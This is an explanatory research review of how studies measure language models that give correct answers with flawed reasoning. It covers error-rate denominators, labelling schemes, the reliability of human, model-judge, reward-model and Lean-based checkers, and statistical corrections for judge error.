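Papers use different denominators for error rates, so readers need to check them before comparing results. Yeadon and colleagues labelled 237 traces. Of these, 130 had a correct answer and correct reasoning, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error along the way. Those 24 are 16% of the correct answers, 22% of the traces with errors and 10% of all traces. *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of finding mistakes in mathematical solutions, reports "process errors" of 51.8% for its Omni-MATH problems. This figure covers only solutions with correct final answers, although the name suggests a share of all solutions.

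Two models can look similar or very different depending on whether correct answers with flawed reasoning are counted as a share of all questions or of correct answers only. Besides accuracy, Mishra and colleagues report "correctness", the share of questions with both a correct answer and no error in the reasoning. GPT-4o scored 73.7% for accuracy and 44.5% for correctness, so it gave a correct answer with flawed reasoning on 29% of all questions. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 45.1% and 13.7%, so it did the same on 31%. As a share of correct answers, the figures are 40% for GPT-4o and 70% for Llama-3-8B.

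### Three published schemes

The LLM-SR shared task, a competition that the XLLM workshop ran in 2025, comes closest to the procedure above. Its traces are answers by Llama-3-8B to logic puzzles, and competitors had to build a system that does three things:

1. Question parsing lists every condition in the puzzle.
2. Trace parsing finds each statement in the trace and the evidence given for it.
3. Verification marks a statement "true" if it follows from that evidence and "false" if it doesn't.

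Question parsing produces the reference list of conditions, the equivalent of step 2 in the procedure. Despite its name, it doesn't label the model's own reading of the question, so a misreading has to show up later, as a statement that its evidence doesn't support. In the bicycle trace, the statement would be "The truck hit the bicycle", the evidence would be the original sentence, and the verdict would be "false".

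The organisers' own worked example shows how hard it is to apply even a short rule consistently. In the puzzle, seven students each travel to the United Kingdom or the United States. In the trace, one condition is dismissed as "not applicable" because it begins "If L goes to the UK" and L's destination is not specified. A condition about Z is dismissed for the same reason, but the official labels are "false" for L and "true" for Z. This difference makes sense only if the annotator goes beyond the stated evidence and uses the solution, where the condition about L determines the answer.

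Systems are scored with F1, which combines the share of a system's output that is correct with the share of the reference that it finds. The system in *LLMSR@XLLM25* (Li, Wan and Sui, 2025) came fifth, scoring 75.33 out of 100 for the conditions, 47.26 for the statements, 20.17 for statements paired with their evidence and 11.64 for verification. Errors at earlier stages lower the verification score, because a verdict counts only if the system has already found the right statement and evidence. Dividing 11.64 by 20.17 suggests that roughly 58% of the verdicts on correctly extracted pairs were right. Li, Wan and Sui attribute the low scores more to logical judgement than to extraction, but the biggest proportional drop comes earlier, when the system has to match statements with evidence.

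Mishra and colleagues asked five models 175 multiple-choice questions on US civil procedure. Their scheme labels both the premises and the conclusion, and counts every step before the conclusion as a premise. A premise can misinterpret the law or the case, invent a fact, or be irrelevant. The conclusion's label depends on both the chosen option and the premises. The bicycle trace fits the label "right conclusion from false premise(s)".

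The group developed the scheme by having people label 120 traces from four of the models. They counted 48 right conclusions, nine of which (19%) came from false premises. Of the conclusions drawn from false premises, 13% were right, far below the 52% in the invented example, so mistakes in the premises seem less likely to end in a right conclusion on these questions.

GPT-4o labelled the traces for the full set of questions, and its labels could be harsh. In one of the paper's examples, a student called Marla has moved to Denver for a two-year course and doesn't know whether she will stay. The trace describes her intentions as "somewhat ambiguous" and correctly concludes that she is legally domiciled in Colorado. GPT-4o labelled this a correct conclusion from false premises, giving as its reason that her intentions are not ambiguous, although the paper elsewhere describes her plans as ambiguous.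 The scheme is also strict by design, because a premise that is true but irrelevant counts as an error and makes the whole trace incorrect. Some of the traces behind a high rate of correct conclusions from false premises may therefore contain valid arguments.

ARBOR treats what a step does and whether it is right as separate questions. A language model first assigns each step one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, making an assumption, checking something or rejecting a possibility, and writes the step's content in a standard form. The model labels each trace five times, and the majority decides each step's label. If each attempt were right 80% of the time and mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But five attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes. On the planning problems, 8.2% of steps were labelled wrongly all five times, so voting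 could not correct them.

An ordinary program then builds a tree of what the trace has established so far and checks each new step against the tree and the rules of the puzzle, so the same operations always lead to the same verdicts. On the bicycle trace, a suitably adapted version would record "the truck hit the bicycle" as a derived result, find that the sentence doesn't support it, and show that the answer depends on it. In Li and colleagues' three sets of puzzles, most wrong answers depended on unsupported derivations like this one, but few correct answers did.

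This works because a program can determine what follows at every point in those puzzles. A program can also check whole traces in iGSM, a set of artificially generated arithmetic problems. ARBOR doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning or ordinary mathematical proofs, where nobody has yet defined the states its program would need to track. For most traces outside such puzzles, a person or a language model still has to decide whether each step is right, and annotators agree less about where the first error is than about whether there is one.

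## How far can the labels be trusted?

Stage labels on traces can come from people, language models, process reward models or ordinary programs, and each kind of labeller makes different mistakes.

| Labeller | Good at detecting | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | Flaws of any kind, given enough time and knowledge | Left-out steps; they also disagree about borderline cases |
| Model judges | Wrong answers, circular arguments | Left-out or disordered steps, when the answer is right |
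| Process reward models | Mistakes inside a single step | Steps that look fine alone but don't follow from earlier ones |
| Programmatic checkers | Any step that breaks the formal rules | A formal version of the question that changes its meaning |

### How often do people agree?

Two annotators can agree often by luck. Suppose each of them labels 80 of 100 traces right and 20 wrong. If they handed out those labels at random, they would both choose "right" on about 64 traces and "wrong" on about 4, so they would agree on 68. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

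κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they actually agree on 84 traces, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, found low agreement between two annotators who labelled traces by style of reasoning, as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. The annotators read 34 traces from a reasoning model and 34 from a non-reasoning one, both versions of Qwen3. The models had to judge inferences on which formal logic and everyday judgement often differ. For example, the inference from "you must recycle this bottle" to "you must recycle this bottle or burn it at home" is valid in standard logics of obligation but sounds wrong in conversation. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond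 chance, was 0.29 for the reasoning model's traces and 0.15 for the other model's.

The annotators had also noted whether each trace explicitly used logical language, appealed to everyday interpretation, or expressed uncertainty. When the researchers derived the categories from these notes, kappa rose to 0.48 for the reasoning model but only to 0.19 for the other. Ozeki and colleagues conclude that the annotators saw the same signals in the reasoning model's traces but combined them differently, while the other model's traces were themselves ambiguous. In one recycling trace, for example, the model cites the logical rule and then sets it aside. One annotator called this everyday reasoning and the other called it mixed.

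With only 34 traces per model, some of these differences could be due to chance. The labels describe style, so the kappas don't measure how well annotators would agree on whether a step is correct. Still, the improvement for the reasoning model is a reason to have annotators mark small, explicit features and to derive the overall label by a fixed rule.

High agreement wouldn't settle the matter either, because two annotators who overlook the same gap agree perfectly.

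### What do model judges miss?

To measure accuracy, researchers need traces whose flaws they already know. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built such a set, called VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". They took mathematics problems with sound solutions and damaged them in four ways that left the right answer in place:

- **Missing premise:** They deleted information from the question, so that the solution relies on something the question never states, such as the number of students in a class.
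- **Missing reasoning:** They deleted an essential step from the solution.
- **Shuffled reasoning:** They put the steps in random order.
- **Circular reasoning:** A language model wrote a new solution that asserts the answer in grand language without deriving it.

This produced 1,001 flawed solutions with right answers. The controls were 861 sound solutions with right answers and 861 flawed solutions with wrong ones. Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, following a rubric with six worked examples. A grade counted as accurate if a sound solution got a 3 or a flawed one got less than 3. The models also solved the original problems themselves.

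The researchers gave the same tasks to 195 people in the United States, each of whom solved three problems and graded nine solutions.

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 80.8% | 94.7% or more |
| Accept a sound solution | 83.1% | 90.5% or more |
| Reject a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 80.3% | 97.4% or more |
| Reject a flawed solution with a right answer | 74.5% | 25.2% to 83.4% |

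The models did very well except on solutions that reached a right answer through bad reasoning. On those, the revised study reports 51.6% for GPT 5, with only GPT o1 scoring lower and Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. In the first version, from May 2026, Sun and colleagues tested six models and reported 47.9% for GPT 5.4 and 78.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT 5.4's score must therefore have risen by at least three points in the revision, so small differences between models shouldn't carry much weight.

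People were only 6.3 points less accurate at grading the flawed solutions with right answers than at solving problems. But the comparison with the models favors people, because they worked only on school-level word problems, while the models' scores include harder competition problems, on which the models graded worse. People also rejected about 17% of the sound solutions, more than any model did, and were close to chance at noticing a missing step.

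### Do judges just check the answer?

Sun and colleagues argue that judges work out the answer, find that the solution's answer matches, and then overlook or excuse flaws in the steps. They call this "answer confirmation bias." Some of the judges' traces fit this pattern closely. In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The damaged solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then jumps to the answer, 25 miles between the stops. DeepSeek R1 pointed out in its trace that the solution never mentioned the 15 miles, but it assumed that the student had used the figure "internally" and gave full marks.

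The researchers had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify the judges' traces to estimate how often judges solved the problem first. On a sample of 100 traces, it agreed with human labels on this question 73% of the time. The published counts imply a kappa of about 0.45, so the classification gives only a rough estimate.

The researchers then looked inside four open models. For one, GPT-oss-20B, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish sound solutions that the model had accepted from flawed ones that it had rejected. The probe was about 89% accurate on new examples of these two kinds, but less than 50% accurate on flawed solutions that the model had accepted. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of the reasoning.

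That result has a simpler explanation. The probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict, because the verdict always matches the soundness of the solution in the training examples. A probe trained on all three groups is more informative, and its accuracy on the accepted flawed solutions was still near chance. But the result varied by flaw. For GPT-oss-20B, a probe identified shuffled solutions with 84% accuracy, while the model rejected only 23% of them. The model therefore had information about the disorder but usually accepted these solutions anyway.

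Finally, the researchers took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and replaced the model's internal activations at the answer with those it produced when the answer was one higher. This changed the verdict to "incorrect" in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model.

This is strong evidence that the answer affects the verdict, but weaker evidence that the right answer had kept the judge from noticing the flaw, because changing the answer adds a new mistake for the judge to find. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-oss-20B first accepts a circular solution to an algebra problem. After the intervention, it rejects the solution because a coefficient is 22 instead of 21, and still doesn't object to the circular argument. A judge that never noticed bad reasoning but always checked answers would change its verdict in the same way. A better test would count how often the judge names the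 original flaw after the intervention.

Models can have similar trouble with flaws that they wrote themselves. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to give a right answer with a deliberately wrong rationale, and then had each model judge its own result. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between writing and judging averaged 0.58. It was 1.00 for GPT-4o and −0.05 for GPT-5. A low score doesn't show which step failed, since the model may have written a sound rationale by mistake and then judged it correctly.

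### Are shuffled steps a fair test?

A shuffled solution contains every step of a good one, so teachers could put the steps back in order, though many would find it annoying. In one example from VAIR, Jake watches a 52-hour show over five days, and the solution calculates Friday's hours before the hours for the days that Friday depends on. GPT 5.4 called the order "not ideal" but found no real logical flaw.

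Shuffling solutions is a fair test of whether judges follow instructions, because the rubric includes a shuffled solution as an example and gives it a grade of 1, calling the order a significant error in reasoning. People received the same rubric. The shorter prompt for the probing experiments was less clear. It told models to reject gaps, invalid steps and invented premises, but didn't mention order.

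Shuffling a solution's steps is a poor test of whether a judge can detect spurious success, because the answer doesn't rest on a false claim and putting the steps back in order gives a valid derivation. A deleted step is a harder case. Yeadon and colleagues, who labelled the physics traces, wouldn't count a missing justification as an error by itself. A circular argument or an invented premise is an error under almost any standard.

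Much of the judges' apparent weakness comes from the two disputed kinds of flaw. The paper breaks down the results of three open models:

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100.0% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |

GPT-oss-20B averages 56% over all four kinds of flaw but 81% over circular reasoning and missing premises alone. Qwen3-235B averages 65% and 87%. Even on the stricter choice of flaws, these judges accepted about a third of the solutions that relied on a premise missing from the question. This matters for stage labels because a misparse also makes a solution rely on something that isn't in the question.

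### Do process reward models do better?

A model trained to score each reasoning step can still miss many flawed solutions. Sun and colleagues tested three such models on the same solutions. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a solution as flagged if any step scored below 0.5. The model flagged 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers. It flagged 91% of the circular solutions but only 49% of those with a missing step. It also flagged about a fifth of the sound solutions.

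The researchers suggest two reasons. A step can be correct in itself but unsupported by what came before, and a model that scores steps may give too little weight to the earlier text.

The other suspected cause is the training data. To save on human labelling, developers often have a language model continue a solution many times from a given step, then label the step by the share of continuations that reach the right answer. A strong model can fill a gap or fix a mistake as it continues, so a flawed step can still get a good label. The label then partly measures how easily a strong model can recover from a flawed step. Sun and colleagues offer both explanations as untested conjectures.

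### What does a proof checker certify?

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules, whether or not the final answer is correct.

But the kernel checks only the formal statement it receives. It doesn't establish that this statement means what the original problem meant, as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. In terms of stage labels, Lean checks how the rules are applied, while whoever wrote the statement is responsible for the parse and the meaning. If someone translates the bicycle sentence as "the truck hit the bicycle", the kernel will accept every valid inference from that mistranslation.

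Translators can drop a condition, leave out half of the question or mishandle Lean's conventions. For instance, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 formal statements, describes an attempt to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of the variable, and those above its degree are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition.

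Programs can catch some of these mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problem statements from five benchmarks and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 findings, including 398 with a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was unprovable or that its conditions contradicted each other. Any conclusion follows from contradictory conditions, so a proof based on them is worthless. These counts aren't an error rate, because many of the variants share problems. The checks also can't determine whether a sensible statement matches the question's intended meaning.

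In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) measured mistranslation directly on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems. They gave two translation models up to 128 attempts at each problem. An automated judge translated the results back into English and compared them with the originals. It approved 97.5% of one translator's statements for the test problems, while human experts approved 62.7%. For the better translator, the judge approved 98.4% and the experts 90.6%.

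With only one attempt per problem, the gap was reversed. A language model approved 58.6% of the better translator's statements, while people approved 88.1%. The number of attempts may explain part of the reversal. If a judge wrongly accepts a bad translation 3% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 128 bad translations is 98%. Real attempts at the same problem aren't independent, but trying until the judge approves still gives it more chances to accept a bad translation.

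Mistranslation can greatly inflate a score. With the better translator and the strongest prover that Ospanov and colleagues tested, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the original test problems. When they gave no credit for proofs of drastically simplified problems, the score fell to 49.2%.

Elsewhere, mistranslation makes little difference to the score. Researchers audited 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* and found 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven had shifted in meaning without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than intended. Experts review every statement in that collection, which probably reduces such errors.

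Model translations that nobody reviews may be much worse. *Magenta* (2026) used problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a model judge rejected 67% of the translated statements that Lean could process. The judge also makes mistakes, so the true share of bad translations may be higher or lower.

A good safeguard is to have people write and review the formal statement before anyone has a proof. *Formal Conjectures* already contained a statement of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, when a counterexample appeared in 2026. A formal proof confirmed the counterexample using that existing statement, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit the proof.

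### How do wrong labels distort a reported rate?

When people or model judges label traces, their mistakes affect the rates that studies report. Two numbers describe such a labeller. Its sensitivity is the share of flawed traces that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound traces that it passes. Take a sensitivity of 0.48 and a specificity of 0.92, close to what the first version of VAIR suggests for GPT 5.4. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 traces are truly flawed:

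| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly flawed** | 48 | 52 | 100 |
| **Truly sound** | 72 | 828 | 900 |
| **Total** | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Of the 120 flags, 72 (60%) are false. The judge is right about most sound traces, but there are so many of them that its false flags outnumber its correct ones. Untrained people might do no better. With the accuracy of the participants in the VAIR study, 67% of the flags would be false.

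Yet the reported rate, 12%, is close to the true 10% only because the false flags happen to roughly offset the missed flaws. If 40% of the traces were flawed, the same judge would report a rate of 24%.

Researchers can correct the rate if they know the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Call the true share of flawed traces π. The observed rate combines correct flags and false ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

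Solving for π gives

π = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.12 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.48 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.40, or 10%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges and uses it to estimate the share of correct responses instead of flawed ones. The correction fixes only the overall rate and doesn't identify which 72 flags are false.

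The correction also needs accurate inputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a small denominator magnifies errors in the sensitivity and specificity. Here the denominator is 0.40. If the true specificity were 0.90, the same 12% would imply that 5% of traces are flawed. At 0.94, it would imply 14%.

The correction is much safer when the judge is more accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to GPT-5.4's decisions about whether pairs of peer-review comments are similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, so the formula's denominator was 0.84.

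Researchers usually estimate the two numbers by having people label a sample of the same traces. Suppose they label 200 at random and find 20 flawed. The corrected 10% then has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula. If the researchers used only the 200 human labels, the margin would be about 4 points. For a judge this weak, the correction adds more uncertainty than the extra 800 traces remove. Other methods combine the human labels with the judge's verdicts more efficiently, but Lee and colleagues show that they can be biased when the labelled sample differs from the traces under study.

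The correction is itself biased if the judge's sensitivity differs between sets of traces. VAIR suggests that it does, since the same judge can catch nearly all circular arguments but few missing steps. Suppose two models each produce flawed traces 30% of the time, but more of the second model's flaws are missing steps, so the judge catches 30% of its flawed traces instead of 48%. The judge flags 20% of the first model's traces and 14.6% of the second's. Correcting both with a sensitivity of 0.48 gives 30% for the first model and 16.5% for the second. The second model would look almost twice as reliable only because more of its flaws are missing steps.

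## How often do correct answers come with wrong reasoning?

Published estimates of how often correct answers come with wrong reasoning range from under 1% to about half. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used a program to check every step of a model's solutions to artificial arithmetic problems. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked reasoning models about the order of events and also checked their reasoning with a program. *ReTraceQA* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) had human annotators read the traces for commonsense questions, and *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did the same for competition mathematics. *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) used a model judge on multiple-choice questions in six languages.

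| Study | Task | Models | Labeller | Published rate | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puduppully and colleagues | Arithmetic with 15, 20 and 23 operations | One very small model | Program | 0.5%, 7.5% and 31.6% of correct answers | 0.5%, 7.5% and 31.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes/no questions on the order of events | Eight reasoning models | Program | 7.8% to 28.0% of all questions | 9% to 50% |
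| Molfese and colleagues | Four sets of commonsense questions | Seven small models | Three of the researchers | 14.7% to 24.0% of all traces | 24% to 42% |
| Guo and colleagues | Competition mathematics | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | Mathematics graduate students | 50.4% of correct answers | 50% |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Factual multiple choice | Six models | Llama 4 Scout | 0.6% to 8.9% of correct answers | 0.6% to 8.9% |

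The last column puts every rate on the same denominator, but the studies still disagree about what counts as wrong.

### When a program checks every step

The arithmetic study comes closest to a clean measurement, because nobody has to judge whether a step is right. Its problems come from iGSM, whose generator records how each answer depends on the quantities in the problem. One of them, in simpler wording, goes like this:

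> Each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

Numbers in iGSM wrap around at 23, much as hours wrap around on a clock, so 39 becomes 16. The solution takes five operations:

1. Ilea per manatee: 18.
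2. Manatees per salt marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21.
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16.
5. Organs per salt marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

The dependency graph for this problem has a point for each quantity and an arrow from each quantity to every other quantity calculated from it. Two arrows lead to the total number of organs per manatee, one from the number of ilea and one from the number of salivary glands, because those are the only organs manatees have in this problem. No sentence in the problem mentions that total, so the model has to work out that it needs one. No path leads from any walrus quantity to the answer.

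The program reads the trace and makes four checks:

1. Every quantity that a step uses has an earlier definition.
2. Each step uses exactly the inputs that the dependency graph gives for it.
3. The arithmetic is right.
4. The trace ends with the quantity that the question asks about.

Suppose that in step 4 a model adds the number of ilea to the number of manatees in the marsh instead of to the number of salivary glands. The manatees and the salivary glands both number 21, so the sum and the final answer are still right. But the trace fails the second check, because the manatees in a marsh aren't organs of a manatee. The program checks which quantities a step combines but not whether the step should add or multiply them, so it can pass a trace that contains a mistake.

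Puduppully and colleagues trained a model from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. It had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, which makes it tiny by current standards. Every trace in its training data was valid and contained no unnecessary steps. They then tested it on 4,096 problems of each length:

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
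| Correct answers | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 20 (0.5%) | 256 (7.5%) | 750 (31.6%) |
| All invalid traces | 49 | 810 | 2,361 |
| Invalid traces that end correctly | 41% | 32% | 32% |

The share of correct answers that came with wrong reasoning rose steeply once the problems were longer than any in the training data. The model produced many more invalid traces and fewer valid ones, but the share of invalid traces that ended in the right answer stayed at about a third at every length from 20 to 23 operations. That is well above the 15% or so that a model would get right by always answering zero.

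Of the 750 invalid traces with correct answers at 23 operations, 384 (51%) parse, define everything they use and get the arithmetic right. They fail only when the program compares them with the problem. In nearly all of these, a step used the wrong quantity. In 234 traces, the wrong quantity or the result of the step happened to have the right value, as in the manatee example. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero, so the mistake did not affect the answer.

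Both kinds of luck are more common in iGSM than in ordinary arithmetic, because there are only 23 possible values and a zero makes any product zero. The program couldn't parse 352 of the other 366 traces, but a garbled trace doesn't necessarily contain bad reasoning. If all 352 were otherwise sound, the rate at 23 operations would fall from 31.6% to about 17%.

The researchers say their results don't extend directly to the largest models. Within iGSM, the share of correct answers with valid traces seems fairly stable. Two runs of the same training differed by more than ten points in accuracy at 23 operations, but the share was 68% in both. Training for twice as long raised the share to only 71%.

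Even a valid trace can overstate a model's reasoning ability. Every iGSM training question asks about the last quantity in a chain of calculations, so a model that always computes to the end of the chain looks as if it is choosing the steps the question needs. To test for this, Puduppully and colleagues kept the problems but asked about other quantities. At 20 operations, the share of correctly answered problems with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of those steps continued along the original chain. For instance, when asked only about the salivary glands, the model tended to calculate the marsh's organs as well. Such steps were still rare, so computing to the end of the chain explains only a small part of the model's success.

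Zhou and colleagues used a program to check much larger models. Their test generator, TRACE, describes events as time intervals and builds on Allen's interval algebra, a system of 13 relations such as "before", "overlaps" and "during". For example, if A is before B and B is before C, then A must be before C. The questions are all yes/no, such as "Is A before C?", and the hardest problems have 16 events and about 60 stated relations. Each model had to write its reasoning as a list of relations, and a solver worked out what the stated facts imply for each pair of events. They counted a correct answer with any wrong step as "spurious guessing".

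The researchers conclude that spurious guessing is worst in mid-sized models. As a share of correct answers, however, it is worst in the smallest:

| Model | Share of all questions | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.8% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 23.8% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 28.0% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 26.0% | 36% |
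| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.2% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.8% | 9% |

The 7B model has a low rate in the middle column only because it gets so few questions right. DeepSeek-R1's average is also hard to interpret because, at the hardest level, 74 of its 200 responses ran past the length limit and so couldn't count as spurious guesses.

The solver is too strict in one respect, because it accepts a step only if the relation exactly matches what all the facts together imply. For example, two facts may leave open whether A is before B or overlaps it, while a third fact, which the model hasn't used yet, rules out the overlap. If the model writes "A is before or overlaps B", it has drawn a correct conclusion from the first two facts, but the solver marks the step wrong. Some of TRACE's spurious guesses may therefore be sound derivations.

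### When people and judges read the traces

No program can check the reasoning behind answers to commonsense questions, so three *ReTraceQA* researchers read 2,421 traces and marked the first error in each. The traces came from seven models with at most 8 billion parameters. On a sample of 100 traces that all three labelled, they agreed very well (kappa = 0.84).

The share of correct answers with an error somewhere in the trace is about 24% for CommonsenseQA, 26% for OpenBookQA, 31% for QASC and 42% for StrategyQA. The paper's introduction describes its own top figure, also 24%, as a share of flawed traces, but the published counts fit only a share of all traces. That share is hard to interpret because the researchers chose the sample to include plenty of wrong answers.

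Many of these errors are false statements of fact. One trace, for example, contains the claim that a bowling alley is not the typical place to throw a ball at pins. The annotators marked the first error whether or not the answer depended on it. A model that goes through eight options can be wrong about one it rejects and still give sound reasons for the one it picks. The figures are therefore upper estimates of how often correct answers rest on wrong reasoning.

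Molfese and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1-mini judge a new set of traces from the same seven models. On average, 68.3% of the answers were correct, but the judge accepted both the answer and the reasoning in 49.7% of cases. If the judge was right, about 27% of the correct answers had flawed reasoning, which is close to the human annotators' result.

Guo and colleagues set a higher standard for MathOlympiadEval, their collection of competition problems. They count a solution as sound only if every step follows from the problem and the steps before it. Three expert annotators reviewed each label in turn. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models from early 2025, gave 117 correct answers to 146 problems with a definite answer, but only 58 of those answers (49.6%) had sound reasoning. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models gave 13 correct answers and no sound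 solutions.

With so few Olympiad problems, the true share of sound solutions could be as high as 25%. The overall figure is more precise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 59%, but it covers more than false claims. In one error type, "solution by guess", a model tries some small cases, spots a pattern and gives the answer without proving that the pattern continues. The annotators were right to mark this, because it leaves a serious gap in a proof, but a student might consider it good tactics in a contest that asks only for a number.

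Ovalle and colleagues used a much easier test. They removed the final answer from each reasoning trace, translated the rest into English if necessary, and had Llama 4 Scout work out which option the reasoning supported. When the tested model's answer was correct, the reasoning failed to support it in only 0.6% to 2.7% of cases for English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Ukrainian, and in 6.3% to 8.9% for Korean.

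These low rates don't contradict the others, because a trace passes this test whenever it supports the option the model chose, even if the reasoning is bad. The earlier bicycle trace, in which the model assumed that a truck would knock a bicycle over, would pass. The Korean figures may also reflect poor translation, since the researchers checked the translations of only 30 examples, all in Spanish. The judge chose the same answer as people on only 62.5% of the 24 comparison traces, so differences of a point or two between models mean little.

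### Wrong steps that the answer doesn't need

Long traces from reasoning models contain a lot of trial and error. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to the mistakes. The researchers divided 1,260 traces from five models into about 248,000 steps, labelled what each step does, and linked it to the earlier steps it builds on. For the mathematics and science questions, they then used a model to judge whether each inference was correct.

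In the reasoning models, most of the wrong steps were not used to derive the final answer. One reason is that these models often check their work as they go, typically with sentences like "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check." They made about 19 of these local checks per trace, compared with about 6 checks of a finished answer. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the new version was more likely to be right than the old one, and the derivation of a correct final answer was much more likely to use it.

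This makes a high count of wrong steps less worrying, but Lee and colleagues found that the links between steps in the text don't match the causal influence of one step on another inside the model. A mistake that later steps in the text don't build on might still have affected the answer.

The result also contrasts with iGSM. At 23 operations, the model used a wrong input in 377 of the invalid traces that passed the other checks and ended correctly. The resulting wrong value went unused in only four of those 377. The iGSM model had learned to write only the steps it needs, so its traces contain no exploratory work where a mistake would be harmless. A long trace with an abandoned error may therefore be less worrying than a short one in which the answer depends on every step.

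Severity labels could help separate harmless mistakes from serious ones. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), several models examine a trace independently, pool their findings and label each defect as neutral, minor, major or fatal. One solution with a fatal defect depends on the claim that all the roots of an equation except 1 have an absolute value below 1. The claim is false in the simplest case, where one root is −2, so the rest of the argument fails.

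Wang and colleagues ran the jury on 1,920 solutions by Nemotron 3 Super to problems from the 2026 AIME. The jury found at least one defect that was more than neutral in 877 of them (46%). That count includes wrong answers and minor defects, so it is not a rate of spurious success. The defects seem to be informative, because when the model retried those problems, it got 76.2% right with a description of what had gone wrong and 71.2% with only the locations of the defects. But the researchers haven't tested whether the jury's severity labels are accurate, so a count of fatal defects is hard to interpret.

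### What moves the rate?

Three quantities determine how many correct answers come with flawed reasoning. Call the share of all traces that are flawed *f*, the chance that a flawed trace ends in the right answer *g*, and the chance that a sound trace does so *c*. Then

share of correct answers with flawed reasoning = *fg* / (*fg* + (1 − *f*)*c*)

For iGSM at 23 operations, *f* is 0.58, *g* is 0.32 and *c* is 0.94, which gives the observed 32%.

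Harder questions mainly raise *f*, the share of correct answers that come with at least one step that the solver rejects. In TRACE, this share rises from 5% at the easiest level to 17% at the hardest for GPT-5-mini, and from 19% to 60% for the 14B model.

Distance from the training data has a similar effect, and in iGSM it seems to matter more than difficulty alone. The rate is only 0.5% on problems with 15 operations, the hardest in the training data, and rises sharply somewhere beyond that point. But longer problems are both harder and less familiar, so this experiment can't fully separate the two effects. Training a second model on problems with up to 23 operations and testing it on the same problems would separate them better.

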